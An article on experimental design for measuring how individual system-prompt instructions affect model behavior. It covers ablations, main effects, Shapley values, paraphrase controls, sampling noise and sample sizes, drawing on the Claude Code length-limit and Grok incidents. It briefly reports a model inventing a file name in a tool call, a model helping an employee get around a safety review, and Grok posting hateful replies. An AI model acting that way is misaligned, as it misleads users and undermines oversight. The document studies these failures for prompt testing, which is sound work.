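# Experiments to find which system prompt instructions change a model's behavior

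## System prompts and the problem of judging a single line

A system prompt is text that a developer writes once and a language model receives at the start of every conversation, before any user message. It usually specifies the assistant's identity and tools, the format of its replies, and the requests it must refuse. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who tested how reliably models obey system prompts, describe a rough consensus that these instructions should apply throughout the conversation and override any later message that conflicts with them.

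Many system prompts contain dozens of instructions, and their developers seldom know what each one does. They can find out by adding or removing an instruction and comparing the model's behavior. This is simple for one instruction, but testing dozens that may overlap or interfere with each other is a problem in the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that developed around crop trials and factory processes.

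### How instructions pile up

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analyzed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Of the words that their noisy classifier could sort, roughly 58% were rules about tools and procedures and about 5% were safety policy. They also tracked changes in the Claude prompts that Anthropic itself publishes, whose dates are certain. Each new version of the prompt for the Sonnet models added or removed 1,319 words on average, for a net growth of 362.

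Studies of coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands, give better evidence than word counts of what happens to a single instruction. Developers keep standing instructions for these agents in files such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. These files are separate from the system prompt but do the same job. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 of them and found that developers often make small additions but seldom delete text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and the median file ended with 39. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were removed in rewrites that deleted at least three quarters of the file, after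 which the file started growing again.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they wrote an instruction. Adding an instruction takes little effort, but deleting one is risky unless somebody remembers the failure that prompted it, and only 0.9% of the instructions in the sample recorded a reason. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. This evidence is correlational, but it fits forgetting and doesn't fit the idea that developers remove rules as they go stale. A maintainer can't easily recover the lost reason by testing, because two instructions may guard against the same failure. Removing either one would then do no harm, but removing both would do a great deal. A complete audit would have to try every combination, which for 39 instructions means about 550 billion versions of the file. Statisticians have experimental designs that answer most of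 the practical question with a tiny fraction of those versions.

Commercial prompts grow for similar reasons. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on the company's coding agent Claude Code, recalls that the team once wrote strong rules to prevent worst cases such as deleted files, knowing that the rules would be wrong for some requests. Anthropic had since cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. It had also found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, other instruction files and the user's message conflicted. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of their 407 files contained both wording that favors brevity and wording that favors thoroughness, though they caution that the two may apply to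 different situations.

### What reading a line leaves out

Patsakis and colleagues compare system prompts to configuration files, which is a good description of how people maintain prompts but a poor one of how prompts work. A programmer defines what each setting in a configuration file does, whereas a sentence in a system prompt has whatever effect the model's training happens to give it. Mu and colleagues point out that models even have to learn to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, because nobody programs that priority directly. Patsakis and colleagues therefore leave open whether the differences they found between prompts change any model's behavior.

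Several published cases show that a line in a system prompt can have effects its wording doesn't suggest. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for odd behavior in a model, edits the prompt, samples new outputs and measures how often the behavior recurs. In one case, a model invented a file name in a tool call because a formatting rule in the system prompt demanded "NO other text" besides the answer. Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Apparently the rule had left the model nowhere to mention the problem. In another case, a line asking the model to be "direct, honest, and bold" led it to help an employee get around a safety review. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such causes exist but not how common they are.

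A more serious example comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok began posting replies that echoed and reinforced hate speech. An update had accidentally restored a set of deprecated instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then ran removal experiments to find the lines responsible and named three in a statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which a careful reviewer might have caught. Another was to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". These two would pass as ordinary style advice, but matching the tone of a hateful thread meant writing hateful replies. xAI published no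 figures from these experiments, so the attribution rests on the company's word.

An instruction can also have its intended effect and still make answers worse in other ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested a prompt meant to make advice on quitting smoking more consistent across different kinds of users. It worked on most measures in most of the six models. Grok 4.3's answers were already long and full of facts, and the prompt made them more consistent but also shorter, with some facts left out.

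Developers who edit prompts seem to predict the result little better than readers do, although the evidence is thin. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) found 101 software projects whose developers had documented changes to their prompts. Only seven had test cases or sample inputs good enough to check a change. In four of these, the output changed as the developer intended, in two it did not change, and in one it changed in another way.

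### The Claude Code length limit

The best-documented case comes from Claude Code. In March and April 2026 its users complained that it had got worse, and on April 23 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three separate changes. On March 4 the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it had introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. On April 16 it had added a line to the system prompt. Each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, patchy decline, and at first Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

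The new line was meant to shorten the output of Claude Opus 4.7, which was about to be released. The model tended to write at length, which helped it on hard problems but used more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The team added the line while preparing Claude Code for the new model. It included the instruction "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and capped final replies at 100 words unless the task required more detail. A tool call is a step in which the model runs a command or opens a file, so the first limit applied to whatever the model wrote between those steps.

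The team tested for several weeks and saw no regression on the evaluations (fixed sets of scored tasks) it ran. It shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Engineers did not run ablations until the later investigation, when they removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and scored the results on a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its April 20 release.

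The 3% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or the random error, or specify whether it meant three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. The drop appeared on one of several evaluations, and a chance drop is more likely across several evaluations than in a single planned test. It also appeared on two models, however, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic attributes the drop to the line "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not name, so outsiders cannot tell what effect the limit would have had alone. Removing the limit was still reasonable, since the only risk was somewhat longer responses.

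After this episode, Anthropic committed to running a broad suite of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to the Claude Code system prompt, and to continuing the line-by-line ablations. Its engineers built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and wrote guidance that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model. Any change that might make the model less intelligent now requires a waiting period, a wider set of evaluations and a gradual release. The company also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code.

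These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt edit improves the output. Cat Wu, a member of the team, replied, "We don't have complete confidence," and added that the team does a lot to avoid making performance worse. A designated owner must approve every change to the system prompt.

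### An invented prompt with eleven instructions

The prompt in the following example, written for an online shop's support assistant, is invented, as are all the numbers. Real prompts are too long for a complete worked example, and the published data on them is too patchy.

| Label | Instruction |
|---|---|
| A | Keep replies under 100 words. |
| B | Be concise. |
| C | Ask for the order number first. |
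| D | Never promise a refund. |
| E | Cite the relevant policy page. |
| F | Reply in the customer's language. |
| G | Apologize once. |
| H | Do not use bullet lists. |
| I | Recheck calculations. |
| J | Offer a human agent after two requests. |
| K | Give a crisis line if the customer mentions self-harm. |

The cases above give little reason to trust untested guesses about these instructions, even plausible ones. For example, A and B look like near-duplicates, so perhaps one of them could go. A may leave too little room for the policy page that E requires or the arithmetic in I, much as the length limit in Claude Code may have displaced useful work. F might do nothing if the model already answers Spanish messages in Spanish. A reader might also guess that K will matter in very few conversations, but that in those it will matter more than the other ten instructions combined.

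### The terms of a test

In a test of this prompt, an *item* is one input, such as a message from a customer whose parcel arrived broken. A *run* is one version of the prompt, defined by the instructions it includes, that the experimenter tests on a set of items. The complete prompt is one run, and the prompt without instruction A is another.

The model produces an output for every item, and the experimenter records a number for that output, called the *response*. The response might be a word count, or 1 if the assistant solved the customer's problem and 0 if it did not. A *grader* is whatever turns the output into that number. Code can count words, but judging whether an answer solved the problem takes a person or a second model, and the experimenter should check the second model against people. Mu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether models had followed their system prompts. They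 compared its judgments with their own on 134 outputs and found 94% agreement.

The same prompt and item do not always give the same output. A model writes one token at a time and usually draws each one at random from the likely candidates, a process called *random sampling*. Two runs can therefore score differently even if the instruction that differs between them has no effect.

Suppose the assistant solves 80 of 100 items with the complete prompt and 83 of 100 without A. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that endless repetition of the test would give. Here it is about 4 percentage points for each score. If the two sets of outputs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 5.5 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

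The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the instruction has no effect on the response. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the example it is about 0.58, and by a common convention researchers call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value does not show that A is harmless, because the test may have low *power*, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If removing A raised the success rate from 80% to 83%, a test with 100 items per run would detect the gain only about 8% of the time.

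Weeks of testing at Anthropic may have found no regression because the tests had too little statistical power. Or the first evaluations may have lacked the kind of task that the length limit damaged, in which case repeating the same tests more times would not have helped. The second explanation seems more likely from Anthropic's account, since the drop appeared once the engineers had broadened the set of evaluations, but nobody outside the company can rule out the first without the sample sizes.

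## What it means for an instruction to have an effect

The effect of an instruction is the difference between a model's outputs on the same items with and without that instruction in the prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a comparison of this kind from 2025. The New York Times put the same 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By the July 11 version, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. But xAI had changed several lines between those dates, so the comparison measures the effect of a whole revision rather than of any one line.

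To measure the effect of one instruction, the experimenter has to specify the rest of the prompt. Let v(S) be the average response when the prompt contains the set of instructions S. The effect of adding instruction i to that prompt is v(S with i) − v(S). The invented shop prompt has eleven instructions, so each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 effects, one for every combination of the other ten. These effects are often not all equal.

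### Two instructions that do the same job

Instructions A ("Keep replies under 100 words") and B ("Be concise") show how far the effects can differ. Suppose the other nine instructions stay in the prompt throughout, and we measure the share of replies under 100 words.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 20% | 80% |
| With A | 80% | 85% |

The *leave-one-out effect* of A is the change when only A is removed from the complete prompt, here 85 − 80 = 5 percentage points. Adding A to a prompt with neither instruction has an effect of 80 − 20 = 60 points. The *main effect* of A is the average of these two effects, (60 + 5) / 2 = 32.5 points. All three numbers are correct, and they are the same for B.

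With more instructions, the main effect averages over more combinations of the other instructions. The historical review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) traces this definition to the statistician Frank Yates, who averaged four separate effects of each factor in a three-factor experiment. Most textbooks give every combination equal weight, though *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) also defines weighted versions.

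Not all papers use "main effect" in the same way. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied the output format, persona and urgency of coding prompts. They describe a main effect as an average influence, but their formula defines it as the effect of a factor "measured in isolation", which for A would be 60 points rather than 32.5. Adding up isolated effects can give badly wrong predictions. For A and B, it would predict 20 + 60 + 60 = 140% short replies. In the paper's experiment, combining a JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency lowered the score of the older model GPT-4o-mini by 12.2 points more than their separate effects predicted.

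Game theory has two measures of the same kind, which researchers use to divide credit for a result among the parts of an input. Both take a weighted average of the change in the result when a part is added to each possible set of the other parts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights. For n parts, the *Banzhaf value* gives every set the weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which makes it identical to the main effect. The *Shapley value* gives a set of t other parts the weight 1/(n × C(n−1, t)), where C(n−1, t) is the number of sets of that size, so every set size has the same total weight.

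With two instructions, the weights are the same, so the Shapley value of A is also 32.5. With three or more, the weights differ. Suppose the prompt had a third length instruction, and any one of the three raised the share of short replies from 20% to 80%, with no further gain from the others. A would then make a difference of 60 points in only one of the four situations, the one where both other instructions are absent. Its Banzhaf value would be 60/4 = 15 points, and its Shapley value 60/3 = 20. Shapley values always add up to the total effect of the instructions together, which is 60 points here, while the three Banzhaf values add up to only 45.

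### Matching the effect to the decision

A maintainer who wants to delete only A needs to know its leave-one-out effect. If a loss of 5 points is tolerable, A can be deleted. By the same reasoning, B can be deleted, but only if A is still there. Deleting both would cause a loss of 65 points, although the two leave-one-out effects add up to 10. The maintainer must therefore measure B again after deleting A, or test removing both together.

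Someone writing a new prompt that doesn't mention length needs the 60-point effect. The main effect is more useful when the rest of the prompt is undecided, or in a first search for instructions that matter, because it would reveal the effects of both A and B, which leave-one-out testing might miss.

The main effect is a poor guide to a small edit of a long prompt, though. Of the 1,024 combinations behind a main effect in the shop prompt, about two thirds contain four, five or six of the other ten instructions, and only one contains all ten. The main effect therefore mostly reflects prompts with about half the other instructions, which the shop would never use. The Shapley value gives the complete prompt a weight of 1/11, which is larger but still small. It suits questions about credit, such as how much of the prompt's total benefit to assign to each line, but few maintainers have to answer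 those.

Exact Shapley values also require the response for every combination. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which scores the individual tokens of a text, avoids this requirement by replacing the language model's prediction with a simpler nearest-neighbor calculation. The more common solution is to test a small selection of combinations, an approach that *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) relates to fractional factorial design.

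### What "absent" means

An experimenter can remove a line by deleting it, replacing it with neutral text of the same length, or replacing it with a line that contradicts it. Deleting F ("Reply in the customer's language") might change nothing, whereas replacing it with "Always reply in English" would probably change almost every reply to a Spanish message. The change after replacement would show that the model obeys instructions about language, but the shop wants to know whether it needs F, and only deletion tests that.

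An experiment can also replace an instruction with a weaker sentence. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) checks whether a useful instruction inside a document is necessary by comparing four versions of the document without it. One version deletes the instruction. The other three replace it with a sentence labeled as background, an optional suggestion, or a related but non-binding note. None of these replacements is neutral, since a model may well follow an optional suggestion.

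Effects are hard to compare when an experiment deletes some parts of a prompt and replaces others. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) tests the parts of a prompt that an automatic optimizer has rewritten. It deletes the role description and the response format, but restores the original task description and context. On the TEval dataset, deleting the response format lowered the score by 0.084, and restoring the original task description lowered it by 0.039. The first drop measures the value of having a response format at all, while the second measures only the value of the optimizer's improvements to the task description, so the results don't show that the response format matters twice as much.

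### Length, position and wording

Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. In most studies that add instructions, length and content increase together. Jadhav and colleagues call this confound inherent to their subject, since prompts with more constraints are longer.

A length control can separate the effect of an instruction's content from the effect of a longer prompt. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) added instructions to the default system prompt of a tool-use benchmark and also tested a version that repeated the default text.

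| System prompt | Average input length (tokens) | Score of Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, repeated | 452 | 23.6 |
| Default strengthened with two instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| Fully strengthened | 448 | 37.5 |

Liu and colleagues ran each version once, and scores on this benchmark can vary by up to about 3% between runs. The gap between 22.9 and 23.6 is therefore negligible, but the jump to 36.0 is far too large for that variation to explain. Length alone clearly did not cause the jump. It is less certain that the added instructions caused the whole increase, because the default and the fully strengthened prompt, as printed, also ask for tool calls in different formats.

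Repeated text is an imperfect control because repetition may add emphasis. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested whether persuasive text misleads models that answer questions about images, and used neutral paragraphs as the control. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with neutral paragraphs but dropped sharply with persuasive ones of the same length. Layout can matter even when the content stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that three models scored 6–8% higher when the conversation history came as separate messages rather than as one block of text. If H is the eighth item in a numbered list, an experimenter who deletes it should at least check that renumbering the list does not change the replies.

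Wording is harder to control, because every instruction has to have some wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls every prompt edit a compound treatment, because it changes both the intended meaning and the surface of the text. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure on its own is not good evidence of gender bias. In a reanalysis of another medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect of demographics or style beyond that of a comparable paraphrase. The method can still detect real effects, such as a clear gender bias on a task of guessing occupations from biographies.

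The same baseline would work for system prompts. An experimenter could compare the effect of deleting A with the effect of rewording a similar amount of text elsewhere in the prompt. This comparison matters most when effects are small or when the response measure counts any change at all. A paraphrase may well alter many individual replies, but it is unlikely to raise the share of short ones from 20% to 80%.

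Whether one wording is enough depends on the claim. To decide whether the exact sentence "Keep replies under 100 words" should stay, the maintainer can test that sentence alone. Testing the broader claim that word limits make replies worse requires several wordings, such as "Use at most 99 words" and "Never write 100 words or more," because the claim is about the instruction's meaning. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests three versions of each instruction line in an otherwise fixed prompt. If three wordings of A had leave-one-out effects of 1, 5 and 9 points, their average of 5 would be a poor predictor of a fourth wording's effect. Testing on thousands more customer messages would not help, because the uncertainty comes from having tried only three wordings.

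### Following an instruction and giving a better answer

A *compliance measure* records whether the model followed the instruction, for example by staying under 100 words, while an *outcome measure* records whether the result was better, for example whether the assistant solved the customer's problem. In the invented example, A raised compliance by 5 points in the complete prompt, but the assistant solved slightly fewer problems with A than without it. That drop could be chance, but a team that tracked only the length of replies would not have checked for it.

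Most of a model's replies can comply with an instruction that has little or no effect. Suppose instruction A asks for short replies. If 85% of replies are short with the complete prompt and 80% are short without A, then A raises the share by only five percentage points. The experimenter therefore has to measure compliance both with and without the instruction.

Format instructions make this distinction less clear, because a grader may not recognize a correct answer in the wrong format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, classified online comments. When a system prompt told it to answer only True or False, it almost always did. With neither that prompt nor worked examples, nearly all its answers broke the format. An exact-match grader would mark those answers wrong even when the model had classified the comment correctly.

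Jadhav and colleagues had this problem with code. When their models wrote programs inside JSON, the line breaks were often formatted in a way that made the code fail, and pass rates fell almost to zero until the researchers corrected for it. They recorded how they had extracted each program so that they could separate formatting failures from reasoning failures. Without that record, a fault in the grading script could have been mistaken for a harmful effect of the JSON instruction. If the real system has the same fault, however, the failures harm its users, and the developer should count them.

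### Instructions that seldom apply

Some instructions matter only for a certain kind of input, called the *trigger*. For K ("Give a crisis line if the customer mentions self-harm"), the trigger is a message that mentions self-harm. Suppose one message in a thousand does so, and K raises the share of suitable replies to those messages from 60% to 98%. The effect is 38 percentage points on those messages but only 0.038 points over all messages, which is too small for any ordinary test to detect.

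K may also affect the other 999 messages. For example, it might sometimes make the assistant offer a crisis line to a customer who writes "this parcel will be the death of me". If this lowers the share of suitable replies to those 999 messages by half a point, the overall effect of K is 0.001 × 38 − 0.999 × 0.5, or about −0.46 points. K then makes the assistant worse on average, but hardly anyone would delete it for that reason, because a missed crisis is much worse than an odd reply about a parcel. The two effects need separate tests, one on messages with the trigger and one on messages without it.

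The experimenter should identify the trigger from the input alone. Selecting conversations in which the assistant mentioned a crisis line would select on the behavior that K changes. J ("Offer a human agent after two requests") is harder to handle because a good first reply may prevent the second request, so the other instructions can influence whether J applies. Using a fixed script up to the second request solves this.

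### Grok's three lines

After the Grok incident of July 2025, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments", according to a statement quoted by Engadget. It blamed three lines in the system prompt, about offending people, matching the tone of a post and replying like a human. In the statement, xAI did not say whether each line was enough by itself to cause the harm, whether all three were needed, or how it measured the harm.

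Including or omitting each of the three lines gives eight versions of the prompt. xAI could have run all eight on the threads that had drawn hateful replies and counted how often each version produced them again, which would have settled this. The table shows invented percentages of hateful replies for four possible explanations.

| Lines present | Any line is enough | All three needed | Tone line alone | Tone line plus either other |
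|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offend | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tone | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Human | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offend, tone | 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Offend, human | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tone, human | 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose the engineers had removed one line at a time from the full set. If any one line was enough to cause the harm, no removal would have helped, and all three lines would have seemed harmless. If the harm required all three, removing any of them would have stopped it, and each line would have seemed fully responsible. This procedure also cannot distinguish a tone line that does harm alone from one that needs either of the others, since in both cases only removing the tone line helps. Testing each line alone cannot distinguish harm that requires all three lines from harm that requires the tone line and either of the others,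 since in both cases no line does harm alone.

xAI's list of three therefore fits opposite explanations. If it came from removing lines one at a time, deleting any one of them might have been enough. If it came from testing each line alone, deleting one or even two might have achieved nothing. xAI removed the deprecated code altogether, so its own fix did not depend on the answer. Another developer who wants to keep one of these lines would need to know.

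An instruction's effect may also depend on the rest of the prompt. According to PolitiFact, xAI had added a public instruction over the preceding weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which Fortune (2025) reported applied as long as Grok could substantiate them. Early coverage connected the hateful posts with this change, and The Decoder reports that xAI later removed the instruction from Grok 3's prompt. However, xAI did not include it in its list of responsible lines. The instruction may have been harmless, or the three lines may have caused the posts only in combination with it. Repeating the eight versions without the public instruction, for sixteen in all, would have distinguished between these possibilities.

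Two of the three lines also combine several directives. The tone line was an instruction for Grok to reflect the tone, context *and language* of a post, so deleting it would also remove the instruction to answer in the user's language. A finer test would split the line into separate directives before deleting any of them.

### Attribution methods

*Attribution methods* start from a reply the model has already written and score how much each part of the prompt contributed to it. They can need much less compute than a full experiment, but they measure something different.

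*ContextCite* (2024) scores text segments by deleting them at random. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), *ContextCite* deletes a random selection of segments, runs the model once on what remains, and records how much the probability of the original reply changes. After many deletions, it fits a linear regression that predicts the change from the segments present, and each segment's weight is its score. The regression uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the raw probability, and it uses Lasso, which sets most small weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this can work with fewer deletions than there are segments, because a model often relies on only a few segments for a given passage.

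*AttriBoT* describes the scores as approximations of leave-one-out effects. That is accurate only if the segments are not redundant with one another. When every segment has a 50% chance of being kept, the regression estimates something close to a main effect on the log-odds scale. For a pair like A and B, it would give both a substantial score even though deleting either one alone changes little.

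Random removal is an experiment on the prompt, but it measures the probability of one particular text. Suppose the assistant has written an 80-word reply. Deleting instruction A might make that exact reply much less likely, which would give A a high score, even though the model might write a different 80-word reply instead. To find out how deleting A affects the length of replies, a developer has to let the model write new ones.

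Other methods use the model's internal activity, without deleting any of the prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) breaks the activity of the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct into interpretable features and estimates how much the features in each paragraph of a 12-paragraph system prompt contributed to a reply. Eight user messages each targeted one paragraph. Compared with a neutral message, each raised the targeted paragraph's share of the attribution, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points depending on the message and the type of feature.

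The changes were all in the right direction, but they were small. When a user wrote of feeling hopeless, the crisis hotline paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.2% in the main version of the method. Der and colleagues checked their estimates by changing features inside the model and observing the effect on other features, which supports the method as an account of internal activity. They did not report deleting the paragraphs and comparing the replies, so the 7.2% cannot show whether the model would have offered the hotline without that paragraph.

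An instruction can also leave a clear trace inside a model without changing much of its computation. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) examined 17 models under 20 system prompts and could identify the type of prompt from the activity in every layer, but the prompts substantially changed the computation in only a few layers. Persona and formatting instructions had deep effects in those layers, while the effects of safety instructions were statistically indistinguishable from those of a minimal prompt. Across the models, deeper internal changes went with larger changes in behavior, so internal measurements may help a developer choose which lines to test first. For K, the developer would still have to delete the line and read the replies to messages that mention self-harm.

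## Random variation and how many responses are needed

The number of replies a developer has to read before judging a line depends on how much the replies vary for reasons unrelated to it. Some of this variation, called *sampling variation*, comes from the model's random choice of tokens. Items also differ in difficulty. The assistant may always answer a question about opening hours and rarely settle a disputed refund, so its score depends on which items are in the test. The effect of an instruction can also differ between items, for example if the 100-word limit in A spoils explanations of refunds but makes no difference to answers about opening hours. Graders' mistakes add variation too.

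Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard survey statistics to language models by treating the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. The variance of a score, which is its standard error squared, then has two parts, one from the choice of items and one from sampling the model's responses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the sampling part is usually larger when both models answer the same questions. Experimenters can reduce the sampling part by repeating each item and averaging the scores.

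A model's overall success rate can stay steady across runs even when sampling causes a lot of variation in individual results. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for ten of the requirements.

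### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Identical requests often produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the model is meant to always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

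The cause is that a computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of that batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting error is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge. When the engineers made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, though a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

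Developers who rent a model can't make that change. Anthropic warns in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has a temperature setting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that successive requests are likely to reach different hardware. An experimenter should therefore alternate between two prompts rather than finish all the runs of one before starting the other, so that changes on the server affect both.

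Even perfectly repeatable outputs would be a poor basis for a decision. Suppose that, on one item, the first token decides whether the reply succeeds, and the good token has a probability of 52%. If deleting A lowers this to 48%, the result at temperature zero changes from always right to always wrong, although the real effect is only 4 percentage points. On another item, deleting A might lower the probability from 95% to 60%, and the result at temperature zero would not change. A customer who words the same complaint slightly differently could easily get the opposite result, and repeating the original wording would never reveal this.

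Setting the temperature to zero turns sampling variation into variation between items, which repeating each item cannot reduce. In an example by Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Temperature zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, it also raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. Wang found the same trade-off on a code reasoning benchmark, where lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 made the questions the main source of variation but left the total about the same. It is sensible to test at the temperature the product uses.

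### Testing both prompts on the same items

In a *paired comparison*, the experimenter runs both prompts on the same items, takes the difference in score on each item, and averages the differences. With m items and r responses per item from each prompt, the variance of the estimated effect is

(σ²_d + 2σ²_s/r) / m

Here σ²_d is the variance of the instruction's true effect from item to item, and σ²_s is the variance of a single response around the average for its item and prompt. Averaging r responses divides σ²_s by r, and the factor of 2 is there because both prompts have sampling error. Averaging over m items then divides both terms by m. Item difficulty does not appear because it shifts both scores on an item equally and cancels in the difference. This is a version of Miller's formula in which both prompts have the same sampling variance and number of responses.

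For the shop prompt, suppose σ²_s is 0.10 and σ²_d is 0.01, so the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between items. At a pass rate of 80%, the total variance of one response to a random item is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Subtracting σ²_s leaves 0.06 for differences in difficulty between items. If each prompt had its own separate set of items, that 0.06 would count twice, once for each prompt.

| Items × responses per prompt | Standard error, same items (points) | Standard error, separate items (points) |
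|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 400 × 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 × 4 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 100 × 20 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Testing 400 items once and testing 100 items four times both take 400 responses per prompt, and with pairing they are almost equally precise. For the same number of responses, new items are always at least as good as repeats, but realistic customer messages take work to write, so repeats are often more practical. Repeats are a worse choice if the instruction helps some customers and harms others. With σ²_d at 0.05, the standard error would be 2.5 points for 400 items tested once and 3.2 points for 100 items tested four times. Even with σ²_d at 0.01, no number of repeats on 100 items brings the standard error below 1 point.

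The gains on real benchmarks can be larger. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. At a 50% pass rate, the smallest difference it can detect between two models is about 11 points if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem. Wang found that pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and that using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### The sample size for a 3-point drop

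Suppose the shop wants to detect a drop from 80% to 77%, about the size of the one that Anthropic found in Claude Code. It wants a 5% significance level and 80% power. A result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to pass that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so it must equal 2.8 standard errors in all. The required number of items is therefore

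m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the effect, here 0.03, and V is the variance of the difference on one item. With separate items and one response to each, V is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the formula gives about 2,800 responses per prompt. (Using the slightly larger variance at 77% for the second prompt would raise this to about 2,900.) With the same items, V is σ²_d + 2σ²_s/r.

| Design | Different items | Responses per prompt |
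|---|---|---|
| Separate items, one response each | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| Same items, one response per prompt | 1,830 | 1,830 |
| Same items, four responses per prompt | 520 | 2,100 |
| Same items, ten responses per prompt | 260 | 2,600 |

Pairing reduces the number of responses needed by about a third and the number of items by two thirds. If the shop has only 520 usable messages, it can still run the test by asking for four responses to each. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to δ², so detecting a drop of 1.5 points would take four times as many.

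The two variances have to come from earlier data or a pilot with at least two responses per item and prompt. The variance among responses to the same item and prompt estimates σ²_s. The variance across items of the average difference between prompts estimates σ²_d + 2σ²_s/r, so subtracting 2σ²_s/r gives an estimate of σ²_d. Some teams run the whole test a few times and measure how much the total score varies, but this estimates only sampling variation, and does so imprecisely. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on individual questions.

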